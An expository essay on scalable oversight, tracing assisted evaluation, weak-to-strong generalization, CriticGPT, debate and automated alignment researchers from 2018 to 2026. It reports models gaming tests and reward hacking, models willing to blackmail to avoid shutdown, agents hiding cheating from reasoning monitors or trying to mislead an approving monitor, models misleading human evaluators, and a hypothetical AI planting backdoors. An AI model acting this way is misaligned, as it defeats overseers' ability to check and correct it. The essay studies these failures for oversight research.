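Leike wanted to keep this safeguard for hard tasks through "recursive human judgments". People would judge each assistance task separately, then use that assistance to judge the task above it, and so on. They would not need to do this for every answer, and he hoped models would save labor by transferring what they learned from one assistance task to another. But he thought people should always be able to trace a verdict back to judgments they could make themselves, and that highly capable systems should always face some chance of supervision,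 even after deployment.

In a February 2023 talk, Leike described an assistant that points out bugs in code while a person checks each one. This is one level of assistance. If the person does not understand the function where a bug is reported, a second assistant could explain what the function does. The person could check that explanation by running a few examples or reading a short part of the code, then use it to judge the bug report, and use the report to judge the whole program.

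Such an audit can be slow. A typical book in the 2021 experiment had about 220 summaries on its first two levels. If checking each one took 1.8 minutes, as a comparison of section summaries did, checking them all would take over six and a half hours, about half the time labelers needed to read a book. A laboratory could audit some books this way but would be unlikely to audit all of them.

OpenAI also had a longer-term aim that is harder to reconcile with Leike's principle. In its 2022 announcement of the critique experiment, Leike, Wu and Yeh wrote that they wanted assistants that people could trust with all the cognitive work of evaluation, so that people could concentrate on communicating their preferences. The two are compatible if assistants do the routine evaluation while people continue to audit a random sample from the bottom up. Without the audits, people would again depend on generalization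 that nobody was checking.

### Systems that act

The 2018 paper also lists worries that are almost absent from the plan. Leike and colleagues warned that an agent pursuing the wrong objective might stop people from switching it off, cheat when nobody is watching, cause irreversible side effects, escape from the computer system meant to contain it, or create other agents to help it. The danger also depends on what an agent can do, and Leike and colleagues considered a single robot arm more limited than an agent with a web browser.

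They hoped that a good enough reward model would solve all of these problems, since people could teach it to penalize such behavior. In assisted evaluation, the assistant would then need to tell people about the agent's actions along the way as well as summarize its final report. A summary alone would not help if the agent had disabled its monitoring before writing the report.

OpenAI set most of this aside in 2022 because language models "aren't independent agents" when they come out of pretraining, and so don't pursue their own goals in the world. This described GPT-3 reasonably well but fit WebGPT less well, since WebGPT already chose searches and followed links, though within a narrow set of commands. It also described models only before the further training that the plan called for.

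By 2026, companies were training language models as agents. Leike, by then at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that reinforcement learning had become much more important since 2022. He had been unsure whether alignment would survive this change, because models might learn to act as agents, pursue harmful goals and deceive people. Claude could by then run standard research workflows mostly by itself, and its coding agent wrote almost all of the research code.

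Some of the behavior Leike reported matches the worries of 2018. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests meant to check its code. Most of the early models with extensive reinforcement learning were willing to blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic responded with examples of good behavior, additional reinforcement learning tasks and synthetic data for reward modeling. According to Leike, this kind of misbehavior had been close to zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. He was describing his own employer's models, and he called the automated audits behind his overall assessment very imperfect.

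Synthetic data can show a model what behavior people would object to before that behavior occurs outside a test. This is much of what Leike and colleagues wanted in 2018 from feedback on outcomes that had not yet happened. In 2026 people could still read the models' work and tell whether an example was good. Leike expected many current methods to work less well once people no longer understood what the models were doing.

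## What became of assisted evaluation after 2022

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist. Leike told Filan that the team wanted to solve the alignment of superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The plan was still to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then have it work on aligning superintelligence.

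### Assisted evaluation in the Superalignment program

OpenAI wanted to train this automated researcher, validate it and then stress-test the whole process. The training would rely on assisted evaluation, and the team would also study how models extend what they learn to tasks that nobody can supervise. To validate the trained model, OpenAI would use software to search for bad behavior and for warning signs inside the neural network. For the stress test, it would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI had admitted in its August 2022 plan that it was neglecting interpretability and robustness, and both were now distinct parts of its approach. Leike still expected to rely heavily on assisted evaluation to align the automated researcher.

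Recursive reward modeling was OpenAI's main direction in 2022. A year later, Leike described it to Filan as one of several scalable oversight techniques, alongside debate and iterated amplification.

Filan asked how the AI could decide what to research next without pursuing a goal over years. Leike answered that people could give it small tasks, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting the next experiment. A person could then judge whether the suggestion looked better than anything they could have thought of, without waiting for the project to end. He wanted AI to take over 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. Nobody could then look at all the work, but he thought people should always stay in the loop, even if they eventually understood only the broad outline of what the AI was doing.

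### Labels from a weaker model

In December 2023 the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a large experiment on what happens when a supervisor is worse at a task than the system it supervises. They could not test this with people and a superhuman model, so they used a small language model in place of the person and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

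They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they fine-tuned the large model on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do at best. The share of the performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}$$

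Here $P_{\text{weak}}$ is the small model's accuracy, $P_{\text{student}}$ is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers. If these are 65%, 80% and 90%, the PGR is 15/25, or 0.6. If the large model trained on the small model's labels only matches the small model's accuracy, the PGR is 0.

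The result may be above 0, even though the training rewards the student for copying all of the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, because a large pretrained model has already learned a lot. If it can write complicated code, it probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked, and the labels only have to bring that out.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Most successful remedy |
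|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | An added reward for confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Intermediate models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on text without labels |

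The reward for confidence encourages the student to keep an answer it is sure of when the label differs. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, a small model trained a somewhat larger one, which then labeled examples for a still larger one. This resembles a recursive chain, but each model replaces the judge instead of helping a person. This method brought only small gains on the language benchmarks and none on predicting preferences.

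The last row of the table matters most for assisted evaluation, because a reward model's job is to predict people's preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They also saw students start to copy their supervisor's errors as training went on. When the two models differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once.

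Leike co-wrote the paper, although a year earlier he had warned that people who rely on generalization without evaluating the harder tasks would be "flying blind". The experiment does not remove that objection. The researchers had the correct answers and could calculate the PGR, while people supervising a superhuman model would not know the ceiling and might not know how well the student was doing. Burns and colleagues also pointed out that a future model may find human mistakes easier to imitate than a large model finds a small model's mistakes. They added that their large models had read plenty of human-level work in pretraining, whereas no model will have read examples of superhuman work.

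### Combining help with generalization

Leike returned to the objection in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post of 20 December 2023. He wrote that applying the new method to tasks people cannot evaluate would be a "leap of faith", and that he was not a fan of taking it. He argued that a superhuman model would probably know when people were taking this leap, which made it a natural point for the model to turn on them.

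Leike still saw several ways to use the method. In recursive reward modeling, the strongest available model could serve as the reward model. It would learn from people's assisted judgments using weak-to-strong techniques, so that it learns what people intended and fewer of their errors. Leike noted that his team had not yet studied whether such a reward model would remain reliable once an agent was trying to score well on it, as earlier reward models had failed to do.

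Either method could also check the other. A laboratory could train a model with assisted evaluation and then score it with a reward model that generalizes from unassisted human labels. Or it could train the model through generalization and have people use an assistant to look for problems in its behavior. Checking seems the safer use, since people would use a disagreement between the two methods only to decide where to look more closely.

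*Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization*, a LessWrong post, argued that researchers can compare the two approaches directly if they assume the model is not scheming against them. To do this, they would withhold the correct answers in some field and see which method performs best without them.

Leike also gave a rough estimate in his post of how much recursion OpenAI would need. His target was models trained with up to about 10,000 times the effective computing power of a human-level model, which he guessed might correspond to two or three steps of recursive reward modeling. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and the relative ease of judging over doing might cover another factor of 10 to 100. That would leave a factor of 10 to 100 for assisted evaluation or other techniques.

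He had some data from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, where labelers could write answers as good as those of some models and could judge answers from models with roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much pretraining compute. But he called the 10,000 figure an educated guess with large error bars. He left superintelligence, which he put at more than ten billion times the compute of a human-level model, for the automated researcher to work on.

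### CriticGPT

The team's scalable oversight group worked on the critics. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. One task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in a directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir-old", would also pass the check, and suggested a more reliable function.

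Most of the training data came from bugs that people inserted on purpose. A contractor took an answer written by ChatGPT, added a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor also ran an existing critic model on the result and was supposed to keep only bugs that the model missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractor then ranked their own description alongside three model-written critiques. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic by RLHF.

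McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on code that nobody had tampered with, and these did much worse. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to, and the researchers suspected that this produced a worse reward model. The result is awkward for recursive reward modeling, which requires a person to judge the assistant's work. Experienced programmers found that difficult even for short pieces of code unless someone told them what was wrong.

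For the tests, other contractors reviewed code. They came from the group that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. Some wrote their reviews from scratch, while others received CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. The researchers used two sets of code, one with inserted bugs and one with natural errors that a labeler had already noticed.

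Raters who did not know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones 63% of the time on natural errors and more than 80% on inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to people writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They were confident that some programmers could do better than the model.

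People with CriticGPT's help wrote much more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The people on these teams contributed mainly by deleting bad comments. CriticGPT's reviews contained trivial complaints and invented bugs far more often than reviews by people alone, and the teams' reviews fell in between. In one respect, an invented bug is worse for a human judge than a missed one, because it can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

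Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. OpenAI therefore used a search that generated up to 28 critiques of each answer, added a bonus to each critique's reward-model score for every passage it commented on, and picked the critique with the highest total. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the search picks the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it picks the longer one. McAleese and colleagues could choose any balance between real and false bugs by changing the bonus, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

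OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a labeler had rated flawless, most of which involved no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases said the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly poor rating to a supposedly flawless answer only 6% of the time. Part of this difference may be because CriticGPT picked out weaker answers, and part may be because the critiques swayed the reviewers.

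McAleese and colleagues gave people harder work to judge than the 2022 critique experiment had, and trained their critic with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They also tested the critic by itself and found that people added little to the detection of bugs. OpenAI had not trained a coding model on the assisted judgments to see whether it wrote better code, because running separate training programs with and without critics was too expensive. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would help, but warned that critics might replace random human errors with consistent ones, which could make training worse. They called critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling and did not know when a second step would make sense.

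### After the Superalignment team

Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, shortly before the CriticGPT paper appeared that summer, over concerns about the priority the company gave to safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike*. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Leike joined Anthropic, where his team resumed work on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, aiming to align an automated alignment researcher.

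Google DeepMind, formerly DeepMind, calls its version of assisted evaluation "amplified oversight." *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, aims for a training signal close to what a person would give if they understood all the reasons behind an AI's output. This standard is stricter than the one from 2018, which only required the person to recognize a good outcome. The paper's main example is debate, with a person still acting as judge. It also proposes monitoring the model and limiting what it can access, in case training leaves it misaligned.

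OpenAI moved more of the routine judging to models. In its 2024 work on deliberative alignment, a grader model scored answers during training against the text of OpenAI's safety rules, so people did not have to label each answer. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on coding tasks. This worked well until they trained the monitored model to avoid being flagged, after which it often kept cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. People write the rules and can examine what a monitor flags, but they do not make the final judgment on each answer.

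### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

By January 2026 Leike was less sure that assisted evaluation would arrive in time. He reported in *Alignment is not solved* that his team spent much of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, where success is difficult to define or check, but made little progress. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable labels did not benefit from reasoning, so the team's techniques had nothing to improve.

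Alignment research is a hard, fuzzy task, and in 2022 Leike had counted on people with AI assistance to judge it. He now suggested starting with the parts that can be scored. For example, researchers can measure weak-to-strong generalization by the performance gap recovered (PGR), and a model's behavior by automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behavior and another grades the transcript. He still expected alignment researchers to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, since it would be in their own field.

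His team tried this in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results on a common forum. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of the methods the researchers had tried was training the strong model to write critiques for its weak supervisor, so assisted evaluation had become one of the baselines.

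The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another of their methods failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated on the mathematics problems by noticing that the most common answer was often right, which let them predict the labels without solving the research problem.

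Each of the nine agents started from a different research direction, which worked better than letting them all choose freely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that proposing these directions was the only meaningful role people had played.

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) cast doubt on even that role in a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small open models to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training. An agent wrote a short paper about its method before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour, and was scored on three to five benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that closed 60% of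 the gap to a perfect result on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, rather than the 40% an ordinary average would give.

For all ten problems, the winning method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods, while the people could not, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Even so, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues thought this left people to choose or build the benchmarks, agents to search for methods, and people to refine what the agents find.

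They also tried something close to the 2022 hope that AI systems would help align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which needed only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing its data for this kind of audit, and the audit covered only the ten problems in the study.

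No person made the final judgment on any single method in these experiments. Anthropic's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made the strongest claim, that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The paper version dropped "reliably" from the title and referred instead to evaluations chosen in advance. That description is more accurate, because some of the benchmarks use a language model to grade the answers, and it can also be wrong.

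Models did most of the checking for cheating as well. A Claude Opus 4.8 monitor read the code of each method before the agent could run it. Another monitor later searched the agents' records and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent had run the same method again, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues noted that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

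The monitor and the agents it checked were the same model, so they may share blind spots. A reader had raised this concern in a comment on Leike's January post, arguing that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by copies of one model loses that protection. Small judgments about what to plot or which result looks interesting also occur throughout a project, so people cannot pick out the doubtful parts and check only those.

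*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, similarly argues that research that is hard to supervise could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI is sabotaging the work and a solution exists. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned. Chen and colleagues cited this danger as a reason to work on problems that already have benchmarks, but acknowledged that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test. They suggested that future software could turn a few examples of a new failure into a benchmark, though someone would first have to recognize those examples as failures.

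## Is work easier to judge than to do?

When nobody has built a benchmark for a failure, people have to judge AI-written alignment research themselves. They can keep up with the AI only if judging the research is easier than doing it. In 2018 Leike and colleagues assumed that evaluation is easier "for many tasks we want to solve". By August 2022 OpenAI was relying on this assumption for alignment research, which it called "substantially easier" to evaluate than to produce, especially with an AI assistant, but it gave no evidence. Leike offered some evidence that December in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*.

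Leike and colleagues had treated yes-or-no questions as an exception, and their remedy was to ask for an explanation as well as an answer. Recent evidence on that remedy is mixed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies of people who solved problems with an AI's advice. On visual pattern puzzles, seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but adding an explanation only made them more confident. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, explanations did more than any other kind of support tested to help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

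### Puzzles, sports and smartphones

Leike began with formal problems, pointing out, as he had in 2018, that most computer scientists believe some problems are hard to solve even though a solution is quick to check. But a reviewer also needs to be able to confirm that no solution exists. A proposed round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once is quick to check, but nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that a network has no such trip. Safety claims are often claims that something is absent. A critic can show that a program has a hidden backdoor by pointing to it, but can't show in the same way that it has none.

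He also argued that any sport worth watching must be easier to judge than to play, since the audience has to see who is ahead. Viewers of the strategy game StarCraft compare the players' armies and economies, and soccer viewers look at the scoreboard. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sport that nobody could follow would lose its audience. We can therefore learn little from the surviving sports about activities that weren't designed for spectators. A viewer who knows the score may also misjudge a single move.

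Leike drew examples on both sides from consumer products. Buyers can easily compare smartphones they could never build. But many nutritional supplements don't contain what their labels claim, and some are contaminated. Buyers can't detect either problem without expensive laboratory equipment. Alignment research could be similarly hard to judge if its faults only appear once people build on it.

Leike wrote that employers judge work in far less time than it takes to do. If they couldn't, he argued, promotions and firings would be essentially random, and companies that didn't evaluate work would do better than those that did. He conceded that employers get an imperfect signal. They can also wait for results. If a product fails after two years, the company learns something about the people who designed it. Leike wanted to avoid training an automated researcher on such long-term outcomes, so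 its judges would have less evidence than a manager does.

### Twelve hours of reviewing

Leike's most relevant evidence came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimated that writing a NeurIPS paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours. Reviewing it might take 12 hours, with four reviewers spending three hours each. When the organizers had two committees review the same papers, the committees agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Leike called this rate incredibly high, given how little effort went into reviewing.

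However, the conference rejects most papers, so two committees would often agree even if they decided at random. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of 400 papers.

| Decision | With 77% agreement | With random decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 54 papers | 25 papers |
| Only one accepts | 92 papers | 150 papers |
| Both reject | 254 papers | 225 papers |
| Agreement | 77% | 62.5% |

The reviewers agree more often than chance would predict, so they clearly recognize something. But when one committee accepts 100 papers, the other rejects 46 of them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiments less favorably than Leike did, noting that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

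Leike also reported 94% agreement on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight. This figure may have the same weakness. If it covers all submissions, and each committee gives the high rating to 3% of them, random choices would produce 94% agreement.

Two committees can agree on a paper and still be wrong, because both can miss the same flaw. Leike therefore claimed only that it is easier to judge a paper for NeurIPS than to write one that gets in. He said the examples suggest the same is true of alignment research but don't prove it.

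He added that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, human researchers would be in trouble too. Someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, so every developer would have to find a solution independently. That outcome would be bad, but this is not evidence that alignment research is easier to judge than to do. Human research is also an imperfect guide to AI research. Scientists write to please reviewers, but they get far less practice at it than a model like InstructGPT, which went through roughly 300,000 training episodes.

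### Work designed to deceive

Leike granted several exceptions, in which work is harder to judge than to do. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

Deception is the more important exception for alignment. Leike warned that work designed to fool the judge may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. In his hypothetical example, a malicious AI writes the code for training another model. It can plant a backdoor in that model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this trick could read the code carefully and still miss the backdoor. An AI assistant could warn the reviewer about the random numbers, but only if it knew the trick and was honest.

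Leike was also unsure whether judging stays easier when people cannot test the work. Programmers normally run code to see what it does. If they suspect it might escape the sealed-off system they run it in, they have to review it first. He thought rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will, for example, delete a file. Reviewers don't have to handle every possible program, and they could insist on short, simple code. But if they end up rewriting the code themselves, the AI has saved them no work.

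### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Leike then answered two objections to recursive reward modeling. One came from Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a 2020 post about experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. They found ways to stop several kinds of cheating, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but they could not stop dishonest debaters from building what they called obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

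A dishonest debater can build a flawed argument from statements that both sides consider about 50% likely. Suppose $F$ is false, but the debater wants the judge to believe it. The debater picks one of these statements, $A$, and claims that $A$ is true and that if $A$ is true, so is $F$. Because $F$ is false, the first claim is wrong if $A$ is false, and the second is wrong if $A$ is true. The honest debater knows that one of the claims must be wrong but not which one.

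The dishonest debater can then defend each claim with two more claims of the same kind. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has less than a 10% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. Mathematicians can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, if an odd number $n$ is prime, dividing $2^{n-1}$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of 1. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. The honest debater runs a similar test on RSA-2048 and proves that the test is reliable.

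The dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 must be prime because it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But someone who could always tell which one was false, for any $X$, could use the answers to factor the number, and nobody is known to have done that. The dishonest debater can say that the honest proof also contains an error somewhere. If the judge can check only a few steps, both arguments look sound.

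Leike replied that recursive reward modeling could handle this example because an assistant can explain how the test works and people can accept the result as sufficient evidence. Barnes and Christiano also doubted that the example would be a problem in practice. They thought the honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof, so failing to find an error in the dishonest argument is weaker evidence than failing to find one in the proof.

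They were more worried about ordinary questions. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they were studying. The honest arguments were also long, and one mistake could invalidate them too. An expert may know the answer from experience with many similar problems but be unable to justify it to a layperson in a reasonable number of steps.

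AI systems can face the same difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation may be short for an AI but far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge. If writing it out this way squares the number of steps, for example, a million steps become a trillion. Debate is supposed to let the judge check only a small part of those steps, but the error in an obfuscated argument can be hidden in the rest.

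Leike replied more generally that recursive reward modeling is not meant for tasks where judging is as hard as doing, so it matters that alignment research is not such a task. With this reply, he answers the objection where a short, understandable test exists, as it does for prime numbers, but concedes it elsewhere. Barnes and Christiano thought people could trust only arguments that were short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors, and that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind. A laboratory that accepted only such arguments would be safer, but it would have to reject a lot of correct research.

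A theoretical proposal from 2025, prover-estimator debate, tries to avoid this problem by changing the rules. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then say which probabilities are too high or too low, which is hard if it doesn't know where its own argument fails. Under these rules, an honest AI can win with about as much computation as its dishonest opponent needs. The result requires the argument to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

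Nobody knows how many real research arguments are stable in this sense. For *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built what they call the first complete working version, using language models trained by reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Answers without reasons

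The other objection came from a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to tell people everything it knows when they know less than it does. Leike retold its example of an AI that predicts biological processes very well but struggles to explain them. The AI designs a new drug by predicting how it will affect the body. People cannot tell from the design whether the drug is safe, and an equally capable assistant cannot explain it to them either. They could run a clinical trial, but it would miss side effects that take many years to appear.

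Leike's answer was to reject work that comes without evidence. Suppose a model writes code that depends on a certain number being prime, but offers no proof because it is relying on something like intuition. The assistant points out the missing proof, and people reject the code without needing to know whether the model is right or is trying to slip in a bug.

If an AI designed ten drugs, nine of them safe, but could give good evidence of safety for only three of the nine, people following Leike's rule would reject six safe drugs along with the dangerous one. Leike accepted that such losses could be substantial, and that people might have to do some tasks themselves although a model could do them well. He thought this mattered less for alignment research, which doesn't have to compete in a market. He also hoped that researchers would learn to read a model's beliefs directly from its neural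 network. He doubted that the problem was common, since his team had struggled to find a clear discriminator-critique gap.

The rule also works only if people can tell when evidence is missing or false. A model that cannot justify its answer honestly might still learn to produce a justification that sounds good.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence of both problems. The researchers trained language models to answer questions and write programs. When the training reward was imperfect, the models learned to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. It became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, the model was not rewarded for explaining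 itself well, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". Under Leike's rule, people would have discarded some of these correct answers.

Reward hacking, which Leike and colleagues had called possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling, was still a problem in 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, a language model learned mathematics from rewards given by another model, the judge. The rewards kept rising, while the share of correct answers rose briefly and then fell. When two models debated in front of the judge during training, both rewards and accuracy increased. The researchers could measure accuracy only because they knew the right answers. Debate is not a complete defense. In other 2026 experiments with a weak AI judge, it improved mathematical reasoning, but debaters also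 learned to exploit the judge.

### How much assistance helps a judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer while the judge asks questions. The tasks included mathematics, coding, logic, questions about images, and reading tests in which the judge could not see the text. When the consultant was randomly assigned a right or wrong answer to argue for, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered the question alone.

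According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most positive findings about debate come from tests that hide the reference material from the judge. In these tests, any assistant that quotes from the hidden text will be useful, but a person supervising a very capable AI might have all the material and still not understand it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges without hiding a text from them. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between two statements, read one exchange between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

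Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser did not help, with accuracy going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weighted voting among several judges who had read a debate worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

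This is encouraging for human judges, but 58% accuracy still means many mistakes, and guessing between two statements would already give 50%. Many of the participants had also started with a false belief about the topic. Carro and colleagues showed that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but they had not trained the debaters to beat these judges, so they did not test whether debate still corrects those beliefs after training has rewarded debaters for winning.

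Other forms of help make people more accurate without making them much better at catching the AI's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 420 people on questions about general knowledge, long texts and deception, and compared them with answers from GPT-5-mini, a small model. On the questions where the model was least confident, they also showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%.

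Most of this gain came from people accepting correct answers. Help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, an increase that could have been due to chance. Xu and colleagues then tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people those the model was unsure about, which is closer to the 2018 scheme. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, but did not rise on any of the three sets of questions about deception. They suspected that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively.

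Legal work shows a similar pattern. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking the legal requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond. The assistant did better than unassisted people on every requirement, so even someone who accepted all its recommendations would improve. People sometimes followed its wrong advice, but they gained more from its correct advice than they lost. Oversight needs people who notice when the assistant is wrong, and these average gains are weak evidence that they do.

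### AI research and its expert judges

Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to the 2018 example of an agent that writes research papers. They took the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect that a tabular model's input data has changed since training. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using AI models, separate credit for computing, and AI reviewers to criticize its drafts. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

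They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, and the original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small, weak tests and settled for negative results that their evidence could not support. One agent, for instance, concluded from a few failed methods that no method of that kind could work. A second run on the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems.

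The AI reviewers were useful but badly calibrated. They found many of the flaws that the experts later considered most serious, such as handpicked data, but listed them beside minor complaints as if they were equally important. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft, but it usually rated the papers weak rejects when the experts considered them clear rejects. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this verdict too much weight.

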